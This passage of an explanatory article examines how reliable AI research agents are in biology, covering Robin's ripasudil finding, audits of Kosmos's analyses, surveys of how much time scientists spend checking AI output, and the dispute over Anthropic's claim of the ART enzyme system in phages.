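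In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound switches on. The activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats, had tripled. This is a clue to how the compound might work, but it doesn't show that the gene causes the increase in phagocytosis. In the second round, the strongest drug was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

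Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, more than four times the 1.75-fold increase that a human analyst found in the same data. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, and both analyses did find an increase. The preprint mentions one difference in method, a correction for background glow that only the human made, but describes its effect as minimal, so the gap remains largely unexplained. Robin can have Finch repeat an analysis ten times and combine the answers, which exposes choices that vary from run to run but not errors that all the runs share.

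The comparison between the two drugs is also uneven. The team tested each drug at the highest concentration it found in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. The team acknowledges in the preprint that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposures.

Parts of the idea were not new. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in sluggish retinal cells from human donors, and the preprint also cites a 2021 study that used ROCK inhibition to restore phagocytosis in retinal cells that lacked a key receptor. Other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Ghareeb and colleagues reply that nobody had proposed using the drugs' effect on phagocytosis to treat the dry form. That seems fair, and the step seems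 modest but real.

The Nature version adds stronger evidence. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), which FutureHouse updated in May 2026, reports that the team repeated the validation in retinal cells derived from human stem cells taken directly from tissue, not only in a long-established cell line. The paper also describes KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. As far as the team knows, nobody had suggested that mechanism before. If it holds up, KL001 will be a better example of an original hypothesis than ripasudil.

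### What the counts can support

The table compares the four tests. The two-day figure for antibiotic resistance comes from Google DeepMind. The other AI times are based on the 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, according to which both systems did their work in hours. The laboratory time for leukaemia is an estimate based on how long such assays usually take.

| Test | AI time | Laboratory time | Proposed | Tested | Succeeded |
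|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first round | hours | days per assay | 30 drugs | 5 | 3 |
| Liver fibrosis | hours | 3 to 4 weeks per batch | 3 targets | 3 | 2 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 2 days | most of a decade, already spent | 5 or 6 explanations | 1 | 1 |
| Macular degeneration | hours | more than a week per round | 30 drugs in the first round | 15 or 20 over two rounds | 3 highlighted |

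The number of drugs that Robin's developers tested is unclear. The text of the preprint describes five in the first round and ten in the second. FutureHouse's announcement gives ten for the first round, and the preprint's list of doses contains 20 treatments, which fits ten in each round. Two of the three successes are ROCK inhibitors, so they amount to a single successful idea.

These success rates don't estimate how often the systems' hypotheses are true, even though they are higher than the 10% and 1% priors in the earlier examples. For leukaemia, specialists chose five drugs from 30, and nobody knows how the other 25 would have done. If those five were the only good ones, the specialists deserve much of the credit. In the liver test, Peltz had narrowed the question to epigenomic changes before Co-Scientist made any suggestions. Robin's developers took the top five drugs from its ranking,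 which is a cleaner test of the AI, but they didn't test any from the bottom for comparison.

On average, about seven of the AI judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. Some agreement was to be expected, because the team had used the experts' choices to help write the judge's instructions. When given the same pair of hypotheses again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Neither result shows that highly ranked drugs work more often.

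A reader's comment on *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests a simple way to find out: include two or three low-ranked candidates in every screen and compare the success rates over time. To distinguish a true success rate of 40% from 20% with the usual 80% power, researchers would need to test about 80 candidates from each group. At three per screen, testing the low-ranked ones would take 27 screens. A large automated screen could test them all at once, and adding a third group chosen at random would show whether either ranking beats chance.

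The essay argues that the systems speed up the wrong part of research. If reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. The rest of the time goes on grants, approvals, growing cells, breeding mice and peer review. Robin's history partly supports this. FutureHouse went from the idea for Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months, but Nature published the work a year after the preprint.

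The argument omits the laboratory time that better hypotheses could save. A laboratory that tests hypotheses one at a time needs ten tests on average to find a true one if one in ten is true, but between three and four if three in ten are. The saving from avoided experiments could be far larger than 5%. The four tests are too small to measure the success rates of Co-Scientist and Robin, so they can't show whether the systems achieve anything like this. The systems have also improved since those tests. The liver test used a version of Co-Scientist built on Gemini 2.0, and Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Newer models have replaced all three.

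The developers acknowledge many of these limits. A press summary from Nature Asia reports that both teams intend their systems to work with scientists, who would always stay involved, and that Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both papers call for better fact-checking, closer links to automated laboratories, and more access to negative and unpublished results. Access to those results matters because a system that reads only about successes will tend to overrate ideas that other laboratories have tried and abandoned without reporting it.

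Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead Co-Scientist, says that a single made-up claim on page ten of an output can invalidate all of it, and that the system needs to learn to indicate when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind describes calibrating confidence on open-ended scientific questions as an unsolved problem. The company is now giving independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its hypotheses in their own laboratories. If they publish failures as well as successes, their results could provide the first useful estimate of how often its hypotheses are correct.

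## Kosmos and a survey of 637 scientists: what it costs people to check AI analyses

Co-Scientist and Robin mainly proposed ideas for researchers to test in a laboratory. Other AI agents analyse existing data, and people can check much of that work at a desk by redoing the analysis or reading the cited papers. The developers of one such agent, Kosmos, and a pair of outside researchers have separately audited it. Their audits give an idea of how often such an agent is wrong. Studies by Google and OpenAI give a rougher idea of how much checking scientists do in ordinary work.

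### How Kosmos turns a dataset into a report

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company whose staff include several of Robin's developers. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos*, a scientist gives it a dataset of up to about five gigabytes and a research objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, running up to ten tasks per cycle. Some tasks go to a data analysis agent, which writes and runs code in a notebook, a file that stores the code with its results. Others go to an agent that searches and reads papers.

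Earlier research agents tended to lose track of their work after a limited number of steps. Kosmos avoids this by storing summaries of every task in a shared record, which its developers call a structured world model. It updates the record after each cycle and uses it to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, and involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a notebook or a paper. The links show where a statement came from, but the notebook may contain a bug, and the paper may not support the statement.

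The developers estimate that a Kosmos run does 4.1 months of an expert's work, assuming two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each paper. Academic groups that tried Kosmos on their own research estimated about six months. Neither estimate includes the time needed to check the reports.

### The developers' audit of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by origin (data analysis, literature or interpretation) and asked expert scientists to judge whether each was right. The experts could read the report each statement came from but not the code or papers behind it, so they had to find their own evidence.

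| Type of statement | What the experts did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the dataset themselves | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the statement followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

The developers published only the percentages and the total, but the counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit them. Because there were only 19 interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for that row is wide, from about 36% to 77%, compared with 74% to 92% for data analysis. Interpretation is therefore very probably less reliable than data analysis, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

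At first, the experts could answer "unsure". The developers reviewed those answers, and where a statement was unclear, they reworded it or added information and asked the expert to decide. An ordinary reader doesn't have this help and would probably be unable to check some of the same statements.

Kosmos made errors both in analyzing data and in drawing claims from the literature. In one analysis, it reported a strong link between two substances in the brains of one group of mice. The expert who redid the analysis found a weak link that could easily have been chance, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the animals. A literature error was subtler. Kosmos wrote that carnosine, a small molecule found in brain and muscle, binds metals and has special roles at the cell membrane, including removing certain harmful chemicals. The expert agreed that carnosine binds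 metals but found little support for the rest, so someone who checked only the part about metals would have accepted the whole sentence.

If a conclusion depends on five data analysis statements, and each has an 85.5% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 46%, assuming their errors are independent.

### Why interpretation does worst

An interpretation adds something the data do not contain, usually a cause or a judgement of importance. In the mouse study, one class of fats contained 31.0% polyunsaturated fats in cooled animals and 30.0% in animals kept warm. Kosmos proposed that this shift helps preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert did not dispute the numbers, but objected that the difference was small, that the untreated mice fell in between, and that other changes in the membrane could cancel it out.

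Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noticed that it makes overly strong claims. Published papers often do the same, so the 1,500 that Kosmos reads per run include many bad examples.

The instructions told experts to assume that the background facts were correct and to judge only the reasoning, so the 57.9% doesn't measure how often the interpretations are true. If the background facts came from one data analysis with an 85.5% chance of being right, the chance that both the facts and the reasoning were sound would be about 50%. Even sound reasoning can lead to a false conclusion about biology. Some of the rejected interpretations may also be true. The expert who rejected the claim about membranes added that further measurements might support it.

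Interpretations are also the hardest statements to check. Redoing an analysis produces a number to compare with the original, but checking an interpretation requires thinking of other possible explanations and working out what evidence would distinguish them. That evidence is often missing from the dataset. For example, Kosmos concluded that cooled mouse brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. The human researchers had already reached the same view about recycling, in work then unpublished, and the two sets of measurements agreed almost perfectly. But the data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, so Kosmos could not rule out new production.

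A study of scarring in the heart shows the same divide. Kosmos and human analysts each used genetic data to look for proteins that might influence scarring. Their lists had 31 proteins in common, and both ranked SOD2 first. Kosmos then suggested that a particular genetic variant changes the amount of SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA attaches. The human researchers checked databases of predicted sites and found none at that position. Checking the list of proteins took only a second analysis, but finding out how SOD2 works requires laboratory experiments, which the team had begun.

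### How long a full check would take

A typical run produces three or four main findings, each with about 25 claims and based on eight or nine tasks. At the audited error rate, 15 to 21 of the 75 to 100 claims would be wrong, with nothing to mark which ones. Redoing the 24 to 36 tasks behind the findings would take 48 to 72 hours, or six to nine working days, if each needed the two hours that the developers allow for an analysis. The run itself can finish overnight, and this estimate doesn't include time to check the interpretations.

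Six to nine days is still little time to spend for four months of work, if the scientist wanted all of that work done, but a person might have skipped much of it. The developers did not assess whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses, and they acknowledge that it sometimes creates measures that are statistically sound but hard to understand. They also write that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so experts have to search the reports for the valuable findings.

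Running Kosmos again is a poor substitute for checking its findings. Separate runs may not reach the same discoveries, and the results depend on how the scientist words the objective and prepares the data. A finding that appears in only one of three runs could be a mistake or a valid result that the other two missed.

### An independent audit in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science* (2025), Humza Nusrat of Henry Ford Health in Detroit and Omar Nusrat of Toronto Metropolitan University tested Kosmos on three questions about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They used only public data and published their audit in the same month as the Kosmos paper, so this kind of check can keep up with AI, at least for a handful of claims.

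Nusrat and Nusrat's main tool was a null model, a simulation of what chance alone would produce. They compared each of Kosmos's choices with thousands of random ones. If many random choices did just as well, Kosmos's choice was nothing special. This check matters because thousands of genes rise and fall together in gene data, so a gene or group of genes picked at random will often seem to predict something.

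| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA damage response genes have a stronger p53 response to radiation | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
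| A 12-gene score predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | 248 patients | concordance index 0.613 | 1.7% |

The first claim concerned p53, a protein that helps cells respond to damaged DNA. Nusrat and Nusrat scored each cell line on five damage response genes before radiation and, six hours after radiation, on nine genes that p53 controls. The correlation between the two scores was weak and in the wrong direction, so they classed the claim as false, though "unsupported" would be fairer. With four cell lines, even a perfect match between the two rankings, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 12. These data could hardly have confirmed or refuted the idea, and Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery.

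CDO1 was the clear success, since only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. But the comparison doesn't account for Kosmos having the same dataset when it chose CDO1. Anyone who searched 10,000 genes in that dataset could expect to find about 39 this good. Kosmos also drew on published work about metabolism and stress, so it may have had better reasons than the correlation. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and that new data would be better. A laboratory could settle the matter by measuring CDO1 in new cell lines.

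The prostate result was mixed, and Nusrat and Nusrat reasonably called the claim uncertain. The score's concordance index, the share of pairs of patients in which it correctly predicts whose cancer returns first, was 0.613, modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Few scores built from 12 randomly chosen genes matched it. The hazard ratio, which estimates how much the risk of recurrence rises with each unit of the score, was 2.46 and highly significant by a standard test (p = 0.007), but 37% of the random scores had an effect at least as large. This is probably because many genes track how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so almost any dozen genes carry some information about the outcome. The comparison of hazard ratios is the weaker of the two, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients.

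Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one uncertain result and one failure, but this leaves out OGT. If each gene is counted separately, one claim in four was well supported. Neither count is large enough to estimate an error rate. The audit suggests that a report's main claim can be wrong even when most of its sentences are accurate, because the developers' 79.4% accuracy figure is for individual statements, while Nusrat and Nusrat tested whole hypotheses.

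### Testing an agent on patients it has not seen

Testing on data the agent has never seen is the best protection against a hypothesis that only fits the dataset it came from. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues did this with OpenScientist, a free, open-source agent, in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Nature Medicine, 16 November 2026). The paper describes five case studies that specialists evaluated. In one, OpenScientist built a model that predicts survival from the proteins in a person's blood, and the model also predicted survival in a group of people whose data the team had kept hidden.

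The preprint *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) came out in March. Scripps AI Enablement's summary describes a similar test in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which OpenScientist's hypotheses held up in a separate group of 162 people. The team also gave OpenScientist a randomised dataset with no real patterns, and it correctly rejected the apparent ones. This second test resembles the negative control that Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend, and testing on a hidden group of patients cannot replace it.

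OpenScientist also completed an analysis of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in 40 minutes, compared with several weeks for human scientists. The scientists had specified the analysis in advance, so OpenScientist did not have to choose the question or method. A fixed plan also makes the output much easier to check, because people can compare it with an existing human answer.

Testing a prediction in a hidden group can show that it works in new people, but not why it works. A protein might predict death because it causes damage, or because it rises in people who are already ill. Another case study proposed a link between tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, and changes in the acidity of the compartments where cells break down waste. A successful survival prediction in a hidden group is no evidence for that mechanism. The researchers were also evaluating their own system,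 and four of them had co-written the Kosmos paper.

Once the hidden data exist, the check takes very little time. Collecting the data is slow because someone has to enrol patients and follow them long enough to learn who survives. If the developers adjust the agent after seeing how it did, they need a new hidden group for the next test.

### How many hours scientists spend checking

Audits by specialists are a poor guide to what happens in ordinary laboratories. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published an early attempt to measure what happens there. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

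Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, gave these figures to Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

If all of them saved seven hours a week, 11% would spend 42 minutes or less (a tenth of the time saved) checking, 43% would spend between 42 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes (a quarter), and 46% would spend longer. The average would be at least 66 minutes, or 16% of the time saved, and could be much higher because "more than a quarter" has no upper limit.

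An hour or two a week is enough to read some code or look up a few references, but far too little to fully check the work of an agent like Kosmos. At an hour and 45 minutes a week, the 48 to 72 hours of checking for a single run would take 27 to 41 weeks.

Two hours a week is also too little for most laboratory work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation, and that validation in those fields means testing in a wet lab. Some respondents may have counted laboratory time, but few cell experiments can be done in so few hours, so most were probably thinking of checks at a desk. If so, the survey greatly underestimates the time needed to verify a biological claim.

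The answers about untested ideas are consistent with this. Of those surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These figures are a first step towards measuring the gap that Google DeepMind described in July, but they count the scientists whose backlogs grew, not the untested hypotheses. The survey also had no comparison group without AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes of a growing backlog, such as the loss of a technician or a grant.

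The study also didn't assess whether the waiting hypotheses were good. Codreanu suspects that most are plausible enough to belong in the queue. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the queue may consist of sound ideas from which scientists would learn little.

The survey has other weaknesses. Hall points out that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. All the respondents worked in the United States or Britain, and the main figures cover every science, including fields where a computer can do most of the checking. The respondents estimated the hours themselves. Google also sells AI and benefits from reports of large time savings. It has less reason to exaggerate how much work checking takes, although a shortage of laboratory capacity supports Google DeepMind's policy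 proposals.

### Follow-up messages and trust

OpenAI's study has the advantage of recording behaviour as well as opinions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did this more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

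The chats don't show whether scientists trusted the other two-thirds. A scientist who runs the code, opens the cited paper, asks a colleague, or decides the answer is useless and closes the window leaves no trace in the chat. Many follow-ups also have nothing to do with doubt. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and a request to shorten a paragraph counts as a revision.

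The link with expertise is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Scientists may take more care when mistakes are harder to spot, or ChatGPT may do worse on difficult requests and leave more to fix. Both are probably true to some extent, but the message counts don't show how much each contributes.

The sample was also unusual. OpenAI explained in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it chose the first group by lottery from scientists who had applied for free access. The lottery makes the group representative of eligible applicants, who were presumably keener on AI than most scientists. To protect privacy, the researchers used software to classify the messages and did not read them, so nobody could check by hand whether the software had recognised follow-ups correctly.

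OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. About 45% said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a China Science Daily article. Respondents still estimated that AI made them almost twice as fast. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts that estimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. His objection also applies to the seven hours in Google's survey.

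Neither company measured whether the checking caught any mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in AI analyses, giving the analyses to scientists who would normally use such output, and recording how many errors they found and how long it took. The mixed-up mice in the Kosmos audit would make a good test case, since the false result looked like an ordinary strong correlation until someone reexamined the data.

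## Anthropic's claim of a new enzyme system in viruses, and the dispute over it

A correct analysis can still leave open whether the result is new and what it means. Both questions came up over the first result from the biology laboratory of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The laboratory had been running since the spring of 2026, but the first news reports, such as Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026), appeared on 18 September. Five days later, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched for about 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses. That weekend, a biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

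### From 1.9 billion protein clusters to 19 reports

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Laboratories use these enzymes routinely, including for the RT-PCR measurements in the Brazilian replication project. Bacteria also have reverse transcriptases, which often help them fight off phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme often sits beside a partner gene and a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but does not use to make a protein.

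In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how they told Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks as they went. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for the human scientists.

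An agent found the announced system during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a jumbo phage, a phage with an exceptionally large genome, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same arrangement, and looked for earlier papers on it. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary search software misses such oddities because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance.

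They named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long, with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat.

ART is compared with CRISPR because of its array. In a CRISPR system, a bacterium stores fragments of viral DNA between short repeats. It copies the fragments into RNA guides, which lead a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Scientists can edit genes with CRISPR because they can supply their own guides. ART's array has a similar layout, with evenly spaced repeats, and it also produces a set of different RNAs. But ART has none of the cas genes that usually accompany a CRISPR array, and nobody has yet shown that its RNAs guide anything.

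Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that nobody intervened during the agents' search, but that Yoon and colleagues directed the analysis that followed, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

### Is the pattern real?

This is the easiest claim about ART to check. Anyone with the DNA sequences can count the repeats in an afternoon. Chance is very unlikely to explain them, because even two 20-letter stretches of random DNA would match only about once in a trillion times. A technical error is more plausible, because software usually assembles genomes from short fragments and makes many of its mistakes in repetitive regions. Such an error would be unlikely if the same array appeared in phages sequenced by different laboratories. Sequencing one phage again in long, unbroken stretches would show within weeks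 whether the array is real.

The array might also be real but unrelated to the enzyme. Agents that search 200,000 clusters are bound to find some unusual pairings by chance. Researchers could test this by picking thousands of other jumbo phage genes at random and counting how often a similar array lies beside them. This test, which resembles the null models that Nusrat and Nusrat used on Kosmos, would take a few days on a computer.

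Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the phage uses the array. Their laboratory tests showed that the array produces distinct short RNAs. They also examined other researchers' published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, and found that up to 8% of its RNA came from the array fifteen minutes after infection. That is a lot for a sequence with no role, but it doesn't show what the role might be.

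The dispute over who noticed the pattern first strengthens the case that it exists. If a team in Copenhagen independently found the same repeats, the repeats are very unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

### Had anyone found it before?

Anthropic claimed that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene, not that it had found a new enzyme. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, which acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system with some similarities.

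Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim in a New York Times article, which ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not yet published anything. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many researchers in the field knew about these systems.

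Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART. This is compatible with Mestre's account, since his team's work was unpublished. But if he is right about the repeats, Claude was not the first to notice them.

A literature search takes hours or days, and an agent can do much of it, but the search can't find a result that exists only in another team's notebooks. In this case, the unpublished work became known only because of a public announcement, about four days later. An independent scientist could check Mestre's account in a similar time by looking at dated drafts, code and laboratory records, if his team agreed to share them.

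Mestre's other concern, that Anthropic trained later models on his team's unpublished information, is harder to check. His team gave Claude this information while regularly using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Anthropic denies this and says that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. José Penadés had a similar suspicion when Co-Scientist produced his unpublished answer about antibiotic resistance, but he had not spent years discussing the work with the system.

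Yoon and colleagues provide evidence for a more ordinary explanation, that the agent could find the repeats in the raw DNA sequence without information from Copenhagen. The session transcripts show the agent examining the DNA and commenting on the repeats, and the team found signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. But the transcripts don't rule out that something in the training data made the agent more likely to look closely at this enzyme.

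Researchers could also plant invented arrays, which no training data could contain, in artificial genomes and see how often the agents find them. This would take days and would show whether the agents can find arrays they weren't trained on, but not whether that ability explains the original find. Researchers could also have asked the model about "jumbotrons" before the nickname appeared in the press. A correct answer would have been strong evidence of a leak, but failure to answer would have proved little, because models fail to retain much of their training data. Only Anthropic can search that data. In 2025 the company changed its consumer terms to let it train on the chats of users who allow it, so an outside auditor would want to know what kind of account Mestre's team had and its settings.

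Nobody has published evidence that settles the question. Anthropic's explanation seems more likely, because the repeats are visible in public data and other specialists apparently knew about them. But outsiders cannot verify what the company says about the training data.

Whether ART is new affects how impressive the agents' work was and how scientists behave, but not whether ART is real or useful. Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute. Teams that hold back a pattern until they understand it now risk losing credit to anyone who can search the same database in a day. Some will respond by publishing patterns earlier, which would add to the number of untested findings.

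### What does the system do?

Nobody has yet seen the enzymes work. Yoon and colleagues write that they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on the RNAs from the array, and that its benefit to the phage is unknown. The New York Times' first report, excerpted in SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), went further and described enzymes "that work in a new way".

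The table lists the kinds of experiments that could fill the gap. The times are rough estimates for a laboratory that already has the phage and the bacteria it infects.

| Experiment | What it could show | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Purify the enzyme and give it RNA and the building blocks of DNA | Whether it copies RNA into DNA | weeks to months |
| Sequence newly made DNA in infected bacteria | Which RNA it copies, and whether that RNA comes from the array | weeks to months |
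| Disable the enzyme, the partner gene and the array, one at a time | What the phage can no longer do without each part | months |
| Image the enzyme with its partner and RNA under an electron microscope | How the parts fit together | months to more than a year |

A failure in the first experiment would be hard to interpret. The enzyme might be inactive, or it might need the partner protein or something else found only in an infected cell. The third experiment has a similar problem, because a phage that grows well in the laboratory without ART might still need it in the wild, where it meets other bacteria and rival phages.

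A molecule designed for a purpose is also much easier to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes proteins designed to bind known targets, so a standard assay could test each one. With ART, researchers first have to work out what to test for.

Related enzymes in bacteria show how little the layout of genes reveals about how an enzyme works. In 2020, biologists described a group of reverse transcriptases that defend bacteria against phages. How they do this remained largely unknown until Sam Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University worked out one example, the biotechnology magazine GEN reported in 2024. That enzyme builds a gene that is absent from the bacterium's own genome, and as a result the infected cell stops growing.

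Other members of the group behave differently. In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė, Burman and their colleagues found that one called DRT9 makes long strings of a single DNA letter. They needed detailed structures, biochemical tests and experiments in living cells to establish this. Another, DRT10, makes DNA that repeats a short sequence, according to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*.

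In both DRT9 and DRT10, the RNA beside the enzyme helps determine what DNA the enzyme makes. Unlike the RNA in CRISPR, it does not guide the enzyme to a target. The RNAs in ART might do either job, or neither. If they are templates for copying, ART could still be biologically interesting but would have much less in common with CRISPR.

Anthropic expects more of ART because, it says, only a handful of other systems share its features, and all of them are programmable and cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a reasonable reason to study ART, but it is weak evidence of what ART does, because the comparison group is tiny and includes only systems that biologists already understand. Biologists also have a strong incentive to study systems that might become tools, so programmable systems are probably overrepresented in that group.

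Scientists took 20 years to learn what CRISPR does. Japanese researchers found its repeats in 1987, and experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from phages. Scientists turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. Understanding ART should take much less than 20 years, since laboratories now have far better tools, including CRISPR. But much of the work still consists of growing phages, changing them and waiting for results.

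### Is finding the pattern the easy part?

In response to the announcement, one biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review took a similar view, crediting the agents with useful laboratory grunt work but not with a discovery.

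Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more favourable. He read the technical report before commenting, and Anthropic's announcement quotes him as calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. The company chose which comments to print, but Zhang is well placed to judge. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how his group searched for new programmable systems, starting from the part of a CRISPR enzyme that holds its RNA guide. By the time the group published the system it found, it had shown that the system's proteins could cut DNA at chosen places in human cells.

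Zhang and the critics disagree less than it seems. He recommended more research, and they object to calling the result a discovery before that research is done. The critics are right that most of the work remains, but calling the search "easy" understates its value. Nobody can read through 1.9 billion protein clusters, and reducing them to 19 reports that a small team can check by hand is useful even if some of the 19 are already known or turn out to be unimportant.

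Anthropic chose to announce ART from among 19 candidates, just as the developers of Co-Scientist and Robin chose which of their results to present. The share of the 19 that prove to be real, new and functional would measure the agents' performance better than any single success.

It would also help laboratories decide how many of these leads to pursue. One such search a week would produce 988 reports in a year. If a team needs a year to work out what one system does, those reports would take nearly a thousand team-years to investigate. Amodei has said that Claude may one day operate laboratory equipment but does not now.

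The dispute was still in the news in mid-October, when the Turkish newspaper Sabah covered it in *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). As of early December, neither Anthropic nor Mestre's team appears to have published an experiment showing what ART does. If Mestre's team ran such experiments during its four years of work in Copenhagen, publishing them may be the quickest way to learn what ART does, and the team now has a strong reason to do so.

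## Rentosertib and other AI-discovered drugs: what clinical trials have shown

A drug candidate is easier to judge than an enzyme system of unknown purpose such as ART, because its developer must say in advance which disease it should treat and how doctors will measure the benefit. AI-discovered drugs have reached every phase of human trials. As of early December 2026, no regulator had approved one, but the FDA was due to decide on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib in March 2027. The trials so far support AI's ability to design molecules more than its choice of biological targets.

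### What "AI-discovered" means

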